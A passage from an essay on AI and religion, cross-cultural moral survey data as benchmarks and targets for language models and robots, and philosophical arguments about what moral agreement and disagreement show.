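There is little evidence about confession or blessings. A robot in Wittenberg has read out blessings in five languages, and developers promised that SanTO, a robot shaped like a Catholic saint, would listen to confessions. *What about spiritual needs?* describes DarumaTO, a robotic version of a Buddhist doll, designed as a companion for lonely elderly people in Japan. The existence of these machines doesn't show whether worshippers will accept them. One American Catholic website launched an AI "priest" and removed its clerical title within two days after a public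 backlash. Critics may have objected mainly to the title or to the idea of a machine in that role, and the backlash doesn't show how many Catholics agreed with them.

### Automation and the decline of religion

If robot preachers weaken religious commitment, machines used outside religious settings might too. In a paper on automation that reports five studies, Jackson and colleagues argue that people turn to religion partly for practical help, such as with illness or the harvest, and that robots and AI make this help seem less necessary.

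The first study covered 68 countries from 2006 to 2019 and used survey answers about whether religion was important in daily life. In countries with many industrial robots, religiosity fell by about 3% per decade, while in countries with few it barely changed. The difference held after accounting for wealth, mobile phones, electricity and similarity between neighboring countries. A second study found a similar pattern across 110 American metropolitan areas.

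These correlations don't show that robots caused the decline. Countries that install many robots also differ from others in schooling, family life and much else, and researchers can't control for every difference. The robots were also mostly factory machines, which are a poor proxy for an AI that answers questions about God.

The third study followed people over time in New Zealand. Those whose jobs were one standard deviation above average in exposure to AI had 45% lower odds of believing in God, but less religious people may choose such jobs. To address this, the researchers compared 5,542 people with themselves at different times and found that the odds of belief were only about 2% lower when a person's exposure was higher. The study also measured exposure indirectly, by rating how important programming was to each occupation. Many programmers in 2009, when the study began, never worked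 with AI.

In a study of 238 mostly Muslim employees at an Indonesian factory that was introducing AI, those who reported working with it more later reported lower religiosity, even after controlling for their initial religiosity. The study lasted three weeks, which is too short to distinguish a loss of faith from the temporary effects of being busy.

Only the fifth study was an experiment. Jackson and colleagues had 1,400 people read about advances in either AI or other sciences and rate how each advance affected their religious conviction. Those who read about AI reported conviction 0.71 points lower on average, and the effect was larger among religious people. This is good evidence that news about AI can make people say their faith is weaker, but not that the change lasts.

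Together, the five studies make a link between automation and religious decline plausible, but the title's claim that automation "explains" the decline is too strong. In a recent American survey by Barna, however, 39% of practicing Christians used AI often or very often at work, compared with 26% of all adults. If using AI at work quickly weakened religion, we would expect the opposite.

### Belief, practice, denomination or country

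Religious practice seems to matter more than religious identity for whether people use AI. In Zheng and colleagues' studies, prayer and attendance predicted asking chatbots for moral advice better than calling oneself religious did. Barna found that 44% of practicing Christians used AI often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 29% of non-practicing Christians and 31% of all adults. But the comparison doesn't adjust for age or income, so the difference might be unrelated to church.

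Belief is more clearly linked to worry about AI. In the Lifeway survey, 67% of churchgoers with evangelical beliefs worried about AI's influence on Christianity, compared with 55% of other Protestant churchgoers. The survey covered only Protestants, so it can't show how they differ from Catholics. In Zheng and colleagues' studies, however, belief in objective moral truth didn't help explain why religious people sought more advice from chatbots.

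Some studies find that religious people are more open to AI, while others find that they are less open. Differences in what the studies measured explain this better than differences between countries, which can't account for both results appearing in the United States. One set of studies measured fear of AI, and the other measured how often people used it for advice.

Most of this evidence concerns Christians, especially American ones. Each of Zheng and colleagues' two studies had about 200 Christians but no more than five Muslims, Hindus, Jews or Buddhists. The evidence about Muslims comes from the Indonesian factory and OpenAI's count of questions, neither of which shows what Muslims would accept from a machine in a religious role. The evidence about Buddhists and Taoists comes from one temple each, and many of the Japanese visitors may not have thought of themselves as Buddhists, since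 people in Japan often take part in several traditions. There is almost no evidence about Hindus and Jews.

The 20-country survey of fears about AI asked about religious workers and included India and Saudi Arabia, but national averages would not separate the effects of Hinduism from those of other features of life in India. Researchers would need to ask the same questions of Hindus, Muslims and Christians within India, and of Muslims in several countries. They would also need to ask separately about looking up a text, giving moral advice and leading worship.

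## National moral data as a guide for language models

Millions of people already ask chatbots moral and religious questions. The companies that build them have to decide whether someone in Cairo and someone in Dublin should get the same answer. Researchers can use national survey data to test whether a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, correctly predicts what people in a country believe. Developers could also use the data to decide how the model should behave there. That decision is part of value specification, which means choosing the values an AI system should act on and stating them in a usable form.

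How well a language model predicts a country's moral views doesn't determine whether it should act on them. A model could predict perfectly that most people in a country condemn divorce and still help a user file for one.

### Predicting the moral foundations of 48 nations

The largest test of prediction used the moral foundations scores of 90,802 people in 48 nations. For *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Zewail and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each nation would answer each questionnaire item. They repeated every question ten times and collected 103,680 answers. They also ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

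The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Dolan reports that the models tended to overestimate care and authority in Western nations and underestimate equality and purity in most nations. For each country, the researchers measured total error as the Euclidean distance between the estimated and real averages for the six moral foundations. A model that was half a point off on every foundation would have an error of about 1.2. The errors were largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa.

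For the nine countries where the researchers had surveyed people in languages such as Arabic and Urdu, the models still underestimated non-Western scores when prompted in those languages. The same pattern appeared in data from 63 countries on the seven moral rules in the theory of morality as cooperation, so it isn't limited to one theory. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, suspects that both the training text and the later training that makes chatbots polite, which often relies on Western reviewers, contribute to the pattern.

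In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail concludes that the models portray less WEIRD nations as less morally concerned than they are. This may be partly due to how people use rating scales. Someone who understood exactly how Egyptians feel about loyalty, but didn't know that they often choose high numbers, would also underestimate their scores. National averages are also least comparable on purity. But a habit of choosing high numbers can't explain why the models overestimated scores on some foundations and underestimated them on others.

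Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the same questionnaire to Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, asking them to answer as people from the 19 populations in the earlier human study. The Llama and Mistral models that Münker examined most closely showed too little difference between countries on authority and loyalty, or were off by a similar amount everywhere. Larger models weren't reliably better. The large Mistral model did better than the small one, but the large Qwen model did worse than its small version. The models did especially badly on Japan, where people may avoid high answers, so differences in how people use the scale could matter here as well. One of the reported errors is 4.3, but two answers on a five-point scale can differ by at most 4 points. The figures can therefore be used to rank the models, but they don't show how many points the models were off.

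### Western and non-Western countries move closer together

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini 13 questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, in which respondents rate how justifiable acts such as abortion or bribery are from 1 to 10. They used the languages of each country's own survey but didn't ask the model to predict anyone's answer. The results therefore show what a user might get by asking in Arabic or Hindi, but don't measure how much the model could report about Egypt or India.

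The gap between WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries was smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys, while distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. Most of the reduction came from five topics: homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. On these, the answers in all languages clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries. The range was clearly narrower, but the paper is inconsistent about whether this made the model stricter or more permissive than non-Western publics.

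The model condemned tax cheating, fare dodging and bribery almost totally in every language, more strongly than people do. On political violence, its answers differed more between countries than people's answers did. "Westernization" therefore describes the results on sex, family and medical ethics, but not the results on these topics.

Models also vary less than people when they interpret stories. In Wu and Piper's *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), people from 14 language and country pairs read summaries of novels and wrote down the moral. Morals from GPT-4o and Gemini were closer to a typical person's than two people's were to each other, but they differed much less across languages than people's did. This is only weak evidence of lost cultural variety, because people who shared a language wrote morals barely more alike than people who didn't. Most of the variety the models missed was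 probably between individuals.

### Dilemmas in several languages

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models up to 10,000 of the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas and compared each model's nine AMCEs with those of all human visitors combined. This tests agreement with a world average, which a model could match perfectly without matching any single country.

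Tests in several languages address the cultural question more directly. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, mention a 2024 study by Vida and colleagues that ran the crash dilemmas in ten languages. Vicario and colleagues cite a 2024 test of multilingual trolley problems by Jin and colleagues among the studies that found only weak agreement with human judgments.

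Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 freely downloadable models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on a wider set of moral dilemmas. In one dataset, native speakers of six languages had judged the dilemmas. The models' agreement with the majority, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Each language had its own dilemmas and judges, so translation can't explain this gap. The models may understand Hindi less well, though, which would lower their scores even without moral bias.

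The researchers also examined the reasons one Qwen model gave. Utilitarian reasoning was most common in every language except Hindi, where deontological reasoning was most common. Another language model labeled the reasons, and an expert checked only 40 examples, all in English or Hindi.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgments therefore don't hold up. A difference between a model's answers in two languages is convincing only if it persists when the labels and order of the cases change.

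### Whether newer models do better

Early language models poorly reflected national moral views. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared many models' judgments with World Values Survey answers on 19 moral topics. The correlation was 0.01 for a large version of GPT-2 and −0.33 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, but 0.44 for the much smaller Gemma 9B. GPT-4o did substantially better than the early models, although the researchers had to question it differently.

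*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a 2024 study of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which naming the country in the prompt brought answers closer to the survey data for over 70% of countries but did not remove the Western bias.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on 101 survey questions for 13 countries. As a baseline, each model answered in English with no country named, and these answers were 0.31 to 0.37 away from the human answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much closer three changes brought the models to the human answers. Negative numbers mean they moved further away.

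| Model | Asked in the local language | Told the user's country | Asked to predict a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language had almost no effect or made the results worse. Asking for a prediction worked best, reducing GPT-5.4's gap by about a fifth, but it barely helped Claude. Predictions improved most on religion, gender roles and work, and least on democracy and trust in institutions.

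The remaining gaps look worse than they are because the researchers compared a single answer from the model with the answers of a whole population. If a country splits evenly between yes and no, either answer leaves a gap of 0.5, so even a perfectly informed model would seem to fail.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, avoided this problem by asking models what share of people would choose each answer. They tested GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 40 countries, using the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The models generally placed countries close to their latest surveyed positions, but their estimates lagged by several years. The models also reproduced only part of the change over time, added movement where there had been little, and rarely reproduced a reversal, such as a society becoming more traditional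 again.

Newer models therefore seem reasonably good at locating countries on a broad map of values. They may still estimate purity incorrectly in Morocco, because the map uses different questions and a country's position on its two axes can be right simply because errors on individual questions cancel out.

### A brother's theft under three standards

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her brother has been stealing from the shop where he works, and asks whether she should tell the owner. Loyalty to her brother conflicts with fairness to the owner. The chatbot's developers could have it follow one moral standard worldwide, a separate standard for each country, or a separate standard for each user.

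A worldwide standard gives everyone who asks the same advice, perhaps to make the brother repay the money and to report him if he refuses. Such a standard is easy to publish and criticize. But it has to give loyalty the same weight everywhere, even though loyalty averages 4.42 out of 5 in Egypt and 3.22 in New Zealand. A weight halfway between would be too low for most Egyptians and too high for most New Zealanders. If the developers don't choose the standard deliberately, it may end up Western, at least on topics like those where GPT-4o-mini's answers clustered in the Western range.

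The foundation data don't justify having the chatbot protect the brother in Egypt and report him in New Zealand, as it might with a standard for each country. Egyptians also score higher on proportionality, at 4.37 compared with 3.61 in New Zealand, so they endorse both sides of the conflict more strongly. The developers can't just compare the two scores within a country either, because one scale may have statements that are easier to agree with.

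The scales also measure the wrong things for this case. Proportionality is about rewarding people for their work, equality is about dividing resources, and neither is about stealing. The loyalty scale isn't specifically about family, and someone can be devoted to their country without caring about their brother.

Even if the loyalty score were the right measure, a national average would be wrong for many people in each country. And if the user is an Egyptian living in Dublin, the developers have to decide whether to use the average for Egypt or Ireland.

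If each user had her own standard, the chatbot would ask what matters to her or infer it from earlier conversations. This avoids judging her by her nationality, but only if the model doesn't use nationality to fill gaps in what it knows about her. Three of the four models in the table moved toward a country's typical answers when told that the user came from there, though the shifts were small. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether models should do this.

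The more serious problem is that the shop owner isn't the user. If the sister says that family always comes first, a chatbot that applies her values will tell her to keep quiet while her brother goes on stealing. She may also have asked because she doubts her own priorities, and then repeating them back to her doesn't help.

For this request, I would combine a few limits that apply worldwide, such as not helping the brother hide the theft, with the user's own account of her situation, rather than use any of the three alone. National data can still be useful as information. If it helps a model predict that her relatives would probably cut her off for reporting him, the model can warn her without treating their view as correct.

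### Country scores as targets for robots

Ng and Kasneci's audit used national data as a benchmark for behavior. They wrote nine scenarios in which a robot must choose whom to help first. The choices included three wheelchair users or one in a burning hotel, a child or a grandparent in distress, and a chief executive or a homeless patient in rehabilitation. GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite made 57,600 decisions in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

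The researchers compared these decisions with scores from the Moral Machine's results website for the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. For each pair of countries, they checked whether the model favored the larger group, the younger person or the higher-status person more often in the country with the higher score. They then calculated

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

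A model that orders every pair correctly scores 1, and a model that treats all countries alike scores 0. The overall score was 0.086, and only Mistral Large, at 0.315, did much better.

Japan's score of 0.00 for saving more people means only that its preference was the weakest in the ranking. Ng and Kasneci's appendix gives the underlying AMCE as 0.374, so visitors from Japan spared the larger group in about 69 of 100 choices. If the top country has an AMCE of about 0.6, the four scores correspond to the following choices.

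| Country | Score for saving more people | Larger group spared, in 100 choices |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.68 | About 76 |
| Mexico | 0.53 | About 75 |
| China | 0.21 | About 71 |
| Japan | 0.00 | About 69 |

Ng and Kasneci state clearly that all four countries lean the same way. They make one mistake in explaining the scale, when they call 0.50 the median country. A score of 0.50 is the midpoint between the weakest and strongest preferences, so most countries could lie on one side of it.

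The audit nevertheless fails a model that always helps the larger group in every country, and 40 of GPT-4o's 48 results on group size were failures of this kind. To pass, a robot would have to help the single hotel guest before the other three more often in Japan than in the United States. The Moral Machine doesn't show that anyone in Japan wants this, because a 69 to 31 split in people's choices doesn't mean they want a robot to pick the smaller group 31% of the time.

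Ng and Kasneci reply that they are describing models, not prescribing what robots should do. They add that local preferences may have to give way to rights and anti-discrimination law, and they worry that a robot that always favors the majority will keep neglecting the same minorities. This concern is reasonable, but it applies equally in Texas and Tokyo. Letting people take turns would address it more directly than a country score would.

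The scores for social status are even less suitable as targets. Mexico's score is the highest of the four, at 0.63, so a robot that followed the scores would put the executive before the homeless patient more often there than in Japan. Yet when Moral Machine users could set a slider for status, they most often chose to treat people of high and low status equally. Ng and Kasneci acknowledge that the data may reflect existing power structures.

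The order of the options is also a concern given Oh and Demberg's findings, because the larger group, younger person or higher-status person was always option A. The researchers checked for bias by subtracting the same amount from every result, but this can hardly change the order of countries. A preference for option A that was stronger in one language than in another could still have distorted the comparison.

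Telling the models which country they were in didn't improve the overall result. Adding examples of local tendencies raised τ to 0.319, but those examples described the preferences the audit was testing for, so the improvement may mostly show that models can follow a description.

The audit's most useful findings don't depend on the country scores. In the American status dilemmas, DeepSeek R1 favored the higher-status person 3% of the time and Gemini 90%. GPT-4o often favored the lower-status person in care settings and the higher-status person in public services. A hospital in any country would want to know that changing its AI supplier could change who gets help first.

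### The arguments over cultural adaptation

The best argument for adapting models to local cultures is that an unadapted model isn't neutral. Its answers reflect its training, so it may give people outside the West advice that fits their lives badly. Dolan's example is a mental health chatbot that puts individual boundaries before family loyalty. Such advice could also spread Western norms, since people tend to move their moral judgments toward what an AI recommends.

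Adapting to a custom is easiest to defend when the custom harms nobody. If a Brahmin asks what to eat in the days after his father's death, a chatbot can explain the mourning rules without telling anyone else to follow them. If it called the choice purely a matter of personal taste, it would be misunderstanding his question.

One argument against adaptation is that models would adapt to their own mistaken picture of a country. A chatbot that underestimated how much Moroccans care about purity would give them advice based on a stereotype. Better data would reduce this error, but a correct average would still be wrong for many individuals. Wedgwood and colleagues also cite research from 2023 in which prompts about a country led a model to justify its answers with stereotypes.

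Adapting language models to national moral data could also slow moral change. Daryani and colleagues warn that treating a society as unchanging encourages people to see its current traits as permanent. If a model's data on a country is several years old, a young woman there might get advice based on views about women's work that her neighbors have already given up.

The most serious objection to having a chatbot adopt the national average concerns people whom the local majority treats badly. In a country where most people say homosexuality is never justifiable, such a chatbot would tell a gay teenager that he is doing wrong. A chatbot that accurately predicted his neighbors' beliefs without adopting them could instead warn him that coming out may be dangerous and help him find someone safe to talk to.

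## What shared and divergent judgments can establish about norms

Where most people believe homosexuality is wrong, developers whose chatbot won't tell a gay teenager that he is doing wrong are going against the majority view. They might defend this by arguing that the majority is mistaken, but that assumes there are moral facts to be mistaken about. Moral realists think there are, and that these facts don't depend on what anyone believes. Some realists treat agreement between societies as evidence of what the facts are, while their opponents argue that societies disagree too much for there to be any. The cross-cultural data bear on both arguments, though less than either side might hope.

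### If every society agrees

In all 130 countries that Awad and colleagues compared, visitors to the Moral Machine tended to spare the larger group. An argument from this agreement to a norm could run as follows:

1. People in every society studied judge that a car should spare the larger group.
2. On such questions, each society is more likely to be right than wrong.
3. The societies reached their judgments independently.
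4. Therefore, a car should probably spare the larger group.

The claim that people agree is the best supported of the three premises. Most Americans also wanted a car to save more lives even when they could choose equal treatment. But the website can't have reached many Hadza foragers or Yasawan villagers, and people in both societies gave unusual judgments about intentions.

Agreement among societies is evidence for a judgment only if they tend to get that kind of question right. Suppose each society is right 60% of the time, and someone with no opinion learns that five independent societies all give the same answer. The chance that the answer is right is then 0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), or 88%. If each society were right only 40% of the time, the chance would be 12%, so their agreement would be evidence against the answer.

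Widely shared moral views have sometimes been wrong. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, note that views about the subordination of women and the treatment of heretics were once widespread, and in some cases almost universal. A moral realist can answer that such views served the people with the power to enforce them. Hardly anyone stands to gain from a rule that cars should kill fewer strangers, so agreement on it is less suspicious.

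The weakest premise is independence. Neighbors and cultural relatives share traits (Galton's problem), so they probably share mistakes as well. Suppose n countries each make an estimate with errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two countries have a correlation of r. The average of all the estimates is then only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

independent equivalent = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

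With an r of 0.2, 130 countries count for about five independent ones (130 / 26.8). Adding countries barely helps, since a thousand would still count for slightly less than five. If r were 0.05, the 130 countries would count for about 17. In the example above, agreement among 130 independent societies would make the answer practically certain, while agreement among five leaves a 12% chance that it is wrong.

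The 0.2 is only an illustration. The correlation that matters is between countries' errors, and nobody can calculate that for moral judgments without already knowing the right answers. A high correlation between countries' answers wouldn't show that their errors are correlated, since two countries can also agree because both are right. Still, the website's visitors were mostly young, educated and male, so they may have had a lot in common wherever they lived, which is one more reason to expect them to share mistakes.

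### Other explanations of agreement

Agreement on a moral view is good evidence that the view is true only if its truth helps explain the agreement. At least three other explanations are possible, and one is contact between countries. Countries share religions, films and schoolbooks, so a moral view can spread from a few places to the rest without anyone checking whether it is true.

Another explanation for shared judgments is that people everywhere face similar problems. The theory behind the seven cooperative rules uses this to explain why societies approve of sharing fairly and returning favors. This explanation doesn't necessarily discredit the rules. If a rule is right because it helps people live together, then explaining how it helps also defends the rule. But a realist who thinks moral truth is independent of human needs can't use this defense.

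The explanation that worries realists most is common evolution, which leads to what philosophers call a debunking argument:

1. Natural selection shaped many of our moral intuitions.
2. It favored intuitions that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true.
3. Therefore, having these intuitions gives us little reason to think they are true.

The preference for saving children is easy to challenge on evolutionary grounds. Ancestors who protected the young left more descendants, so we would expect people everywhere to want to save a child even if a child's life mattered no more than anyone else's. *Evolution and Moral Disagreement* describes a version of this argument based on disagreement. If our ancestors had evolved differently, we would have had different moral beliefs, so creatures who might have existed could dispute even a belief that every human shares.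 Darwin, for example, imagined that if people were raised like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a duty to kill their brothers.

The debunking argument is strongest against intuitions that selection clearly favored, so it has little force against, for example, a preference for pedestrians who obey traffic signals. People have also argued themselves out of some attitudes that evolution probably encouraged, such as indifference to foreigners. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* goes further and argues that debunkers can't explain why human values have become steadily more liberal over history. It attributes the trend to liberalism being objectively correct.

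Cross-cultural studies of judgments about machines can't confirm or refute that claim because nearly all of them asked people only once. Even a clear trend toward agreement could have another explanation. Fitzpatrick (2014) points out in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* that globalization might reduce moral diversity because one culture comes to dominate the others, which would not be progress toward the truth.

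Sauer (2019), in *The Argument from Agreement*, even uses agreement to argue against moral realism. If moral facts existed independently of our minds, the argument goes, we should expect a lot of moral disagreement, but we don't find much. One could defend this expectation by comparing morality with astronomy, where people disagreed for centuries about facts that were hard to discover. But other philosophers expect moral facts to produce agreement. Which expectation is right depends on how easily people can discover moral facts, and surveys don't measure that.

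### Mackie's argument from relativity

The best-known argument from disagreement is the one the philosopher John Mackie published in 1977. In outline:

1. Moral codes vary a great deal between societies, periods and social groups.
2. Differences in ways of life explain this variation better than distorted perceptions of objective values do.
3. Therefore, there are probably no objective values.

Mackie thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. The link between a country's rule of law and its respondents' preference for sparing lawful pedestrians likewise looks more like the effect of a way of life than a failure to perceive a moral truth about jaywalking.

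Moral judgments vary less across cultures than Mackie's argument implies, at least for the main preferences in crash dilemmas, which varied in strength but not in direction. Attitudes to purity and blame for accidents offer stronger support for the argument.

The larger problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) observes, is that the explanation from ways of life is neutral about whether moral facts exist. People might approve of monogamy because they grew up with it, and also be right. At most, the explanation means that realists can't cite moral codes as evidence for their view. Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, is surprised that so many philosophers think disagreement undermines realism.

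Realists also reply that people who seem to disagree may share the same values but apply them in different circumstances. One society may accept polygamy and another reject it because their conditions differ, even though both hold the same basic principles. Mackie knew of this reply but gave it little weight.

People in different countries sometimes give different moral judgments because their circumstances differ rather than their norms. Suppose people in two countries think that pedestrians who take avoidable risks should have less protection. One country has a safe crossing on every block, while in the other the nearest is a mile away. People in the second country will be more forgiving of someone who crosses illegally, and a survey will record a moral difference even though both groups hold the same principle. Researchers could check for this by describing the crossings in the question.

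Disagreement about facts can have the same effect. Two people who both want fewer murders may disagree about the death penalty because only one of them thinks it deters killers. Some disagreement about AI judges may be of this kind.

### Which disagreements would survive full information?

Realists can't explain every disagreement this way. In the 1950s, the philosopher Richard Brandt studied the Hopi of the American Southwest, whose children sometimes tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived long, and nobody objected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, Brandt looked for but didn't find a factual belief that would explain the difference from white American attitudes, such as that birds feel no pain or are rewarded in an afterlife.

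The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias turned such cases into a general argument:

1. If people can discover objective moral facts, most moral disagreement would disappear among people who were rational, impartial and fully informed.
2. The evidence suggests that a lot of it would remain.
3. Therefore, people probably can't discover objective moral facts, perhaps because there are none.

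Doris and Plakias's main evidence is research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on honor in the American South. Nisbett and Cohen sent employers letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. In one version, he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée. In another, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, Southern employers were more sympathetic than Northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief. Doris and Plakias argue that Northerners and Southerners agree about what happened and have nothing to gain from their answers, so more information wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

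Brian Leiter, Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser doubt that this is a real disagreement. They suggest that Southerners may only be readier to forgive the killing, or may condemn it less strongly, rather than hold the opposite view. Fraser and Hauser prefer a study in which urban Maya and Western internet users judged a harmful act to be worse than a failure to act that caused the same harm, but rural Maya in the Mexican state of Chiapas didn't. This is a better example because the rural Maya apparently don't treat the distinction as morally important. The distinction also matters for cars, since a car that swerves into someone acts, while one that stays on course arguably only fails to prevent a death.

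The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objects more generally that the same words and practices can mean different things in different cultures, so people who seem to disagree may be talking about different things. This resembles the problem of measurement invariance. Doris and his coauthor Stephen Stich answer that if this difficulty could not be overcome, nobody could use the evidence, including realists who want to show that people agree.

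Fitzpatrick's objection is the most damaging. Realists don't claim that people's first reactions will agree. Many of them think people find moral truth through reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls. A person starts with their most confident judgments, looks for principles that explain them, and revises either the judgments or the principles until they fit with each other and with what the person knows about the world. The participants in these studies probably never did this. They gave quick answers based on norms they had absorbed growing up, so their disagreement doesn't show whether they would still disagree after reflection.

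Stich argued that reflection won't help much, because people who start with different norms will mostly just tidy up those norms. Fitzpatrick answers that a really coherent set of beliefs is hard to achieve and may require big revisions, but concludes that nobody can yet say who is right. In research by Jonathan Haidt, people kept moral judgments even after they ran out of reasons for them, which gives some support to Stich's pessimism.

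Fitzpatrick adds that the same objection applies to agreement, which may come from a shared inheritance rather than from inquiry. Most of the data on moral judgments about machines have this limitation. People who take a few seconds to choose between two pictures of a crash are reporting a moral intuition, so millions of matching choices aren't evidence of normative convergence, that is, agreement on what ought to be done. Researchers could get better evidence by asking people in several countries the same questions before and after they learn the facts and hear one another's arguments, and checking whether the differences shrink.

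### Agreement on a rule and conflict over cases

The moral beliefs that almost everyone accepts tend to be very general, such as that pain is bad or that parents should take care of their children. Neither is specific enough to determine what a machine should do when it can relieve one person's pain only by neglecting another's.

Doris and Plakias describe an unpublished experiment in which people probably shared their values but reached opposite verdicts. American and Chinese students read about a town where a murder would set off deadly ethnic riots unless the authorities punished someone at once, so the authorities framed an innocent man. The Americans tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right. The two groups didn't differ significantly on factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer or whether riots would cause pain.

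Fitzpatrick sees some agreement even here. The Chinese students tended to hold the townspeople responsible for the innocent man's punishment, which suggests they thought he had been wronged. Both groups seem to value individual liberty and peace in the community, but to differ over which should take priority.

A questionnaire that asks only whether liberty and peace are important would miss disagreements about how to weigh them when they conflict. Suppose a company builds a system to moderate videos, and someone uploads a true recording that is likely to start a riot. People in two countries could all agree that truth and public safety matter, yet most people in one could want the video removed while most in the other want it left up. The company could not use their agreement to decide what the system should do. It would need to ask how likely a riot must be and how many people it must endanger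 to justify removing the video, and whether a warning label would be enough.

### Counting countries or counting people

Claims about what "humanity" thinks also depend on how answers are weighted. Awad and colleagues' global ranking pooled everyone's choices, so countries with more respondents had more influence. Their cluster analysis weighted each country equally, so one respondent in the smallest sample had as much influence as more than 4,400 respondents in the largest.

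Neither method gives every person in the world equal weight. To do that, researchers would have to weight each country by its population, which can reverse a result. Suppose 40% of people support a rule in a country of 1.4 billion, and 70% support it in two other countries, with populations of 60 million and 5 million. Average support is 60% if each country counts equally, but 41% if each person does.

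The choice of weights matters less for the main results of the Moral Machine. If every country spares the larger group more than half the time, any weighted average will also be more than half, though the weights can change how strong the preference looks. The weights could determine whether a majority accepts the push in Footbridge, which only 51% accepted on average. Acceptance was low in China, so weighting China by its population would probably bring the figure below half.

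A world average can give equal weight to each country, since countries make traffic laws, or to each person, since people are the ones hit by cars. Neither average should matter much for a decision that one country can make for itself. They matter more for a product that behaves the same everywhere, and its makers should report both averages.

### Harris's attack and the authors' disclaimer

The most direct way to use the data would be to treat them as a vote and program cars to follow whatever most people prefer. Savulescu and colleagues report that the philosopher John Harris rejected this idea, calling the Moral Machine research "useless" and finding it outrageous that citizens or companies might decide who dies on the basis of mere preference.

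Harris is right that a preference isn't a justification. In smaller studies with trolley dilemmas, many people favored compatriots over foreigners, and some discriminated by race or disability. The Moral Machine did not test preferences about race or nationality. If it had, its results might have included widely shared preferences that no government should act on.

Awad and colleagues wrote that policymakers need not follow public opinion, even on sparing children. But they argued that a government that gives children no special status should be ready to explain why, and to handle the strong backlash that will "inevitably" follow when a car sacrifices children. They also warned that the right rules would be useless if people rejected them and refused to use the cars.

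"The Moral Machine Experiment" warns that if governments give children no special status, a strong backlash will "inevitably" occur when a self-driving car sacrifices children. This uses the data to forecast public acceptance, which can be useful even to a government that intends to overrule the public. But "inevitably" is too strong. The website recorded which outcome people clicked on, not how they would react to a real crash, and support for favoring children weakened when people could choose equal treatment. A better forecast would come from describing a crash and the rule the car had followed, then asking people whether they would still ride in such a car.

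The cars people say everyone should have can also differ from the cars they would buy. In earlier research by the Moral Machine's makers, 76% of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. But on a scale from 1 to 100, participants rated their willingness to buy at 50 for a car that protects them and their families, and at 19 for a car that would sacrifice them. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that governments shouldn't leave the choice to buyers, because everyone would want other people to own the cars that sacrifice their passengers.

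Relying on moral theory instead of public judgment is difficult because moral theories conflict. Utilitarians would divert a trolley to save five people, some deontologists would refuse, and a strict egalitarian might toss a coin. Philosophers also build their theories partly on their own intuitions, which, like other people's, can change with the wording of a case. Savulescu and colleagues argue that ignoring the public would replace the tyranny of the majority with a "tyranny of the unusual few".

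### Collective reflective equilibrium

The proposal called collective reflective equilibrium in practice uses public judgments as one input to deliberation. Researchers first screen the data by discarding answers that depend on the order or wording of the questions, checking that participants understood the questions and had time to think, and making sure the sample represents the population. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what they do. For example, fewer than 45% of pregnant women in surveys say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but more than 90% of those who receive that diagnosis do.

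Citizens' juries, where feasible, and policymakers and experts then compare the remaining judgments with the main ethical theories. A judgment gains support from each theory it fits, and the groups should reject any judgment that conflicts with most reasonable theories, however popular it is. In ordinary reflective equilibrium, a person would also revise the theories, but the aim here is only to find a policy that people with different theories can accept.

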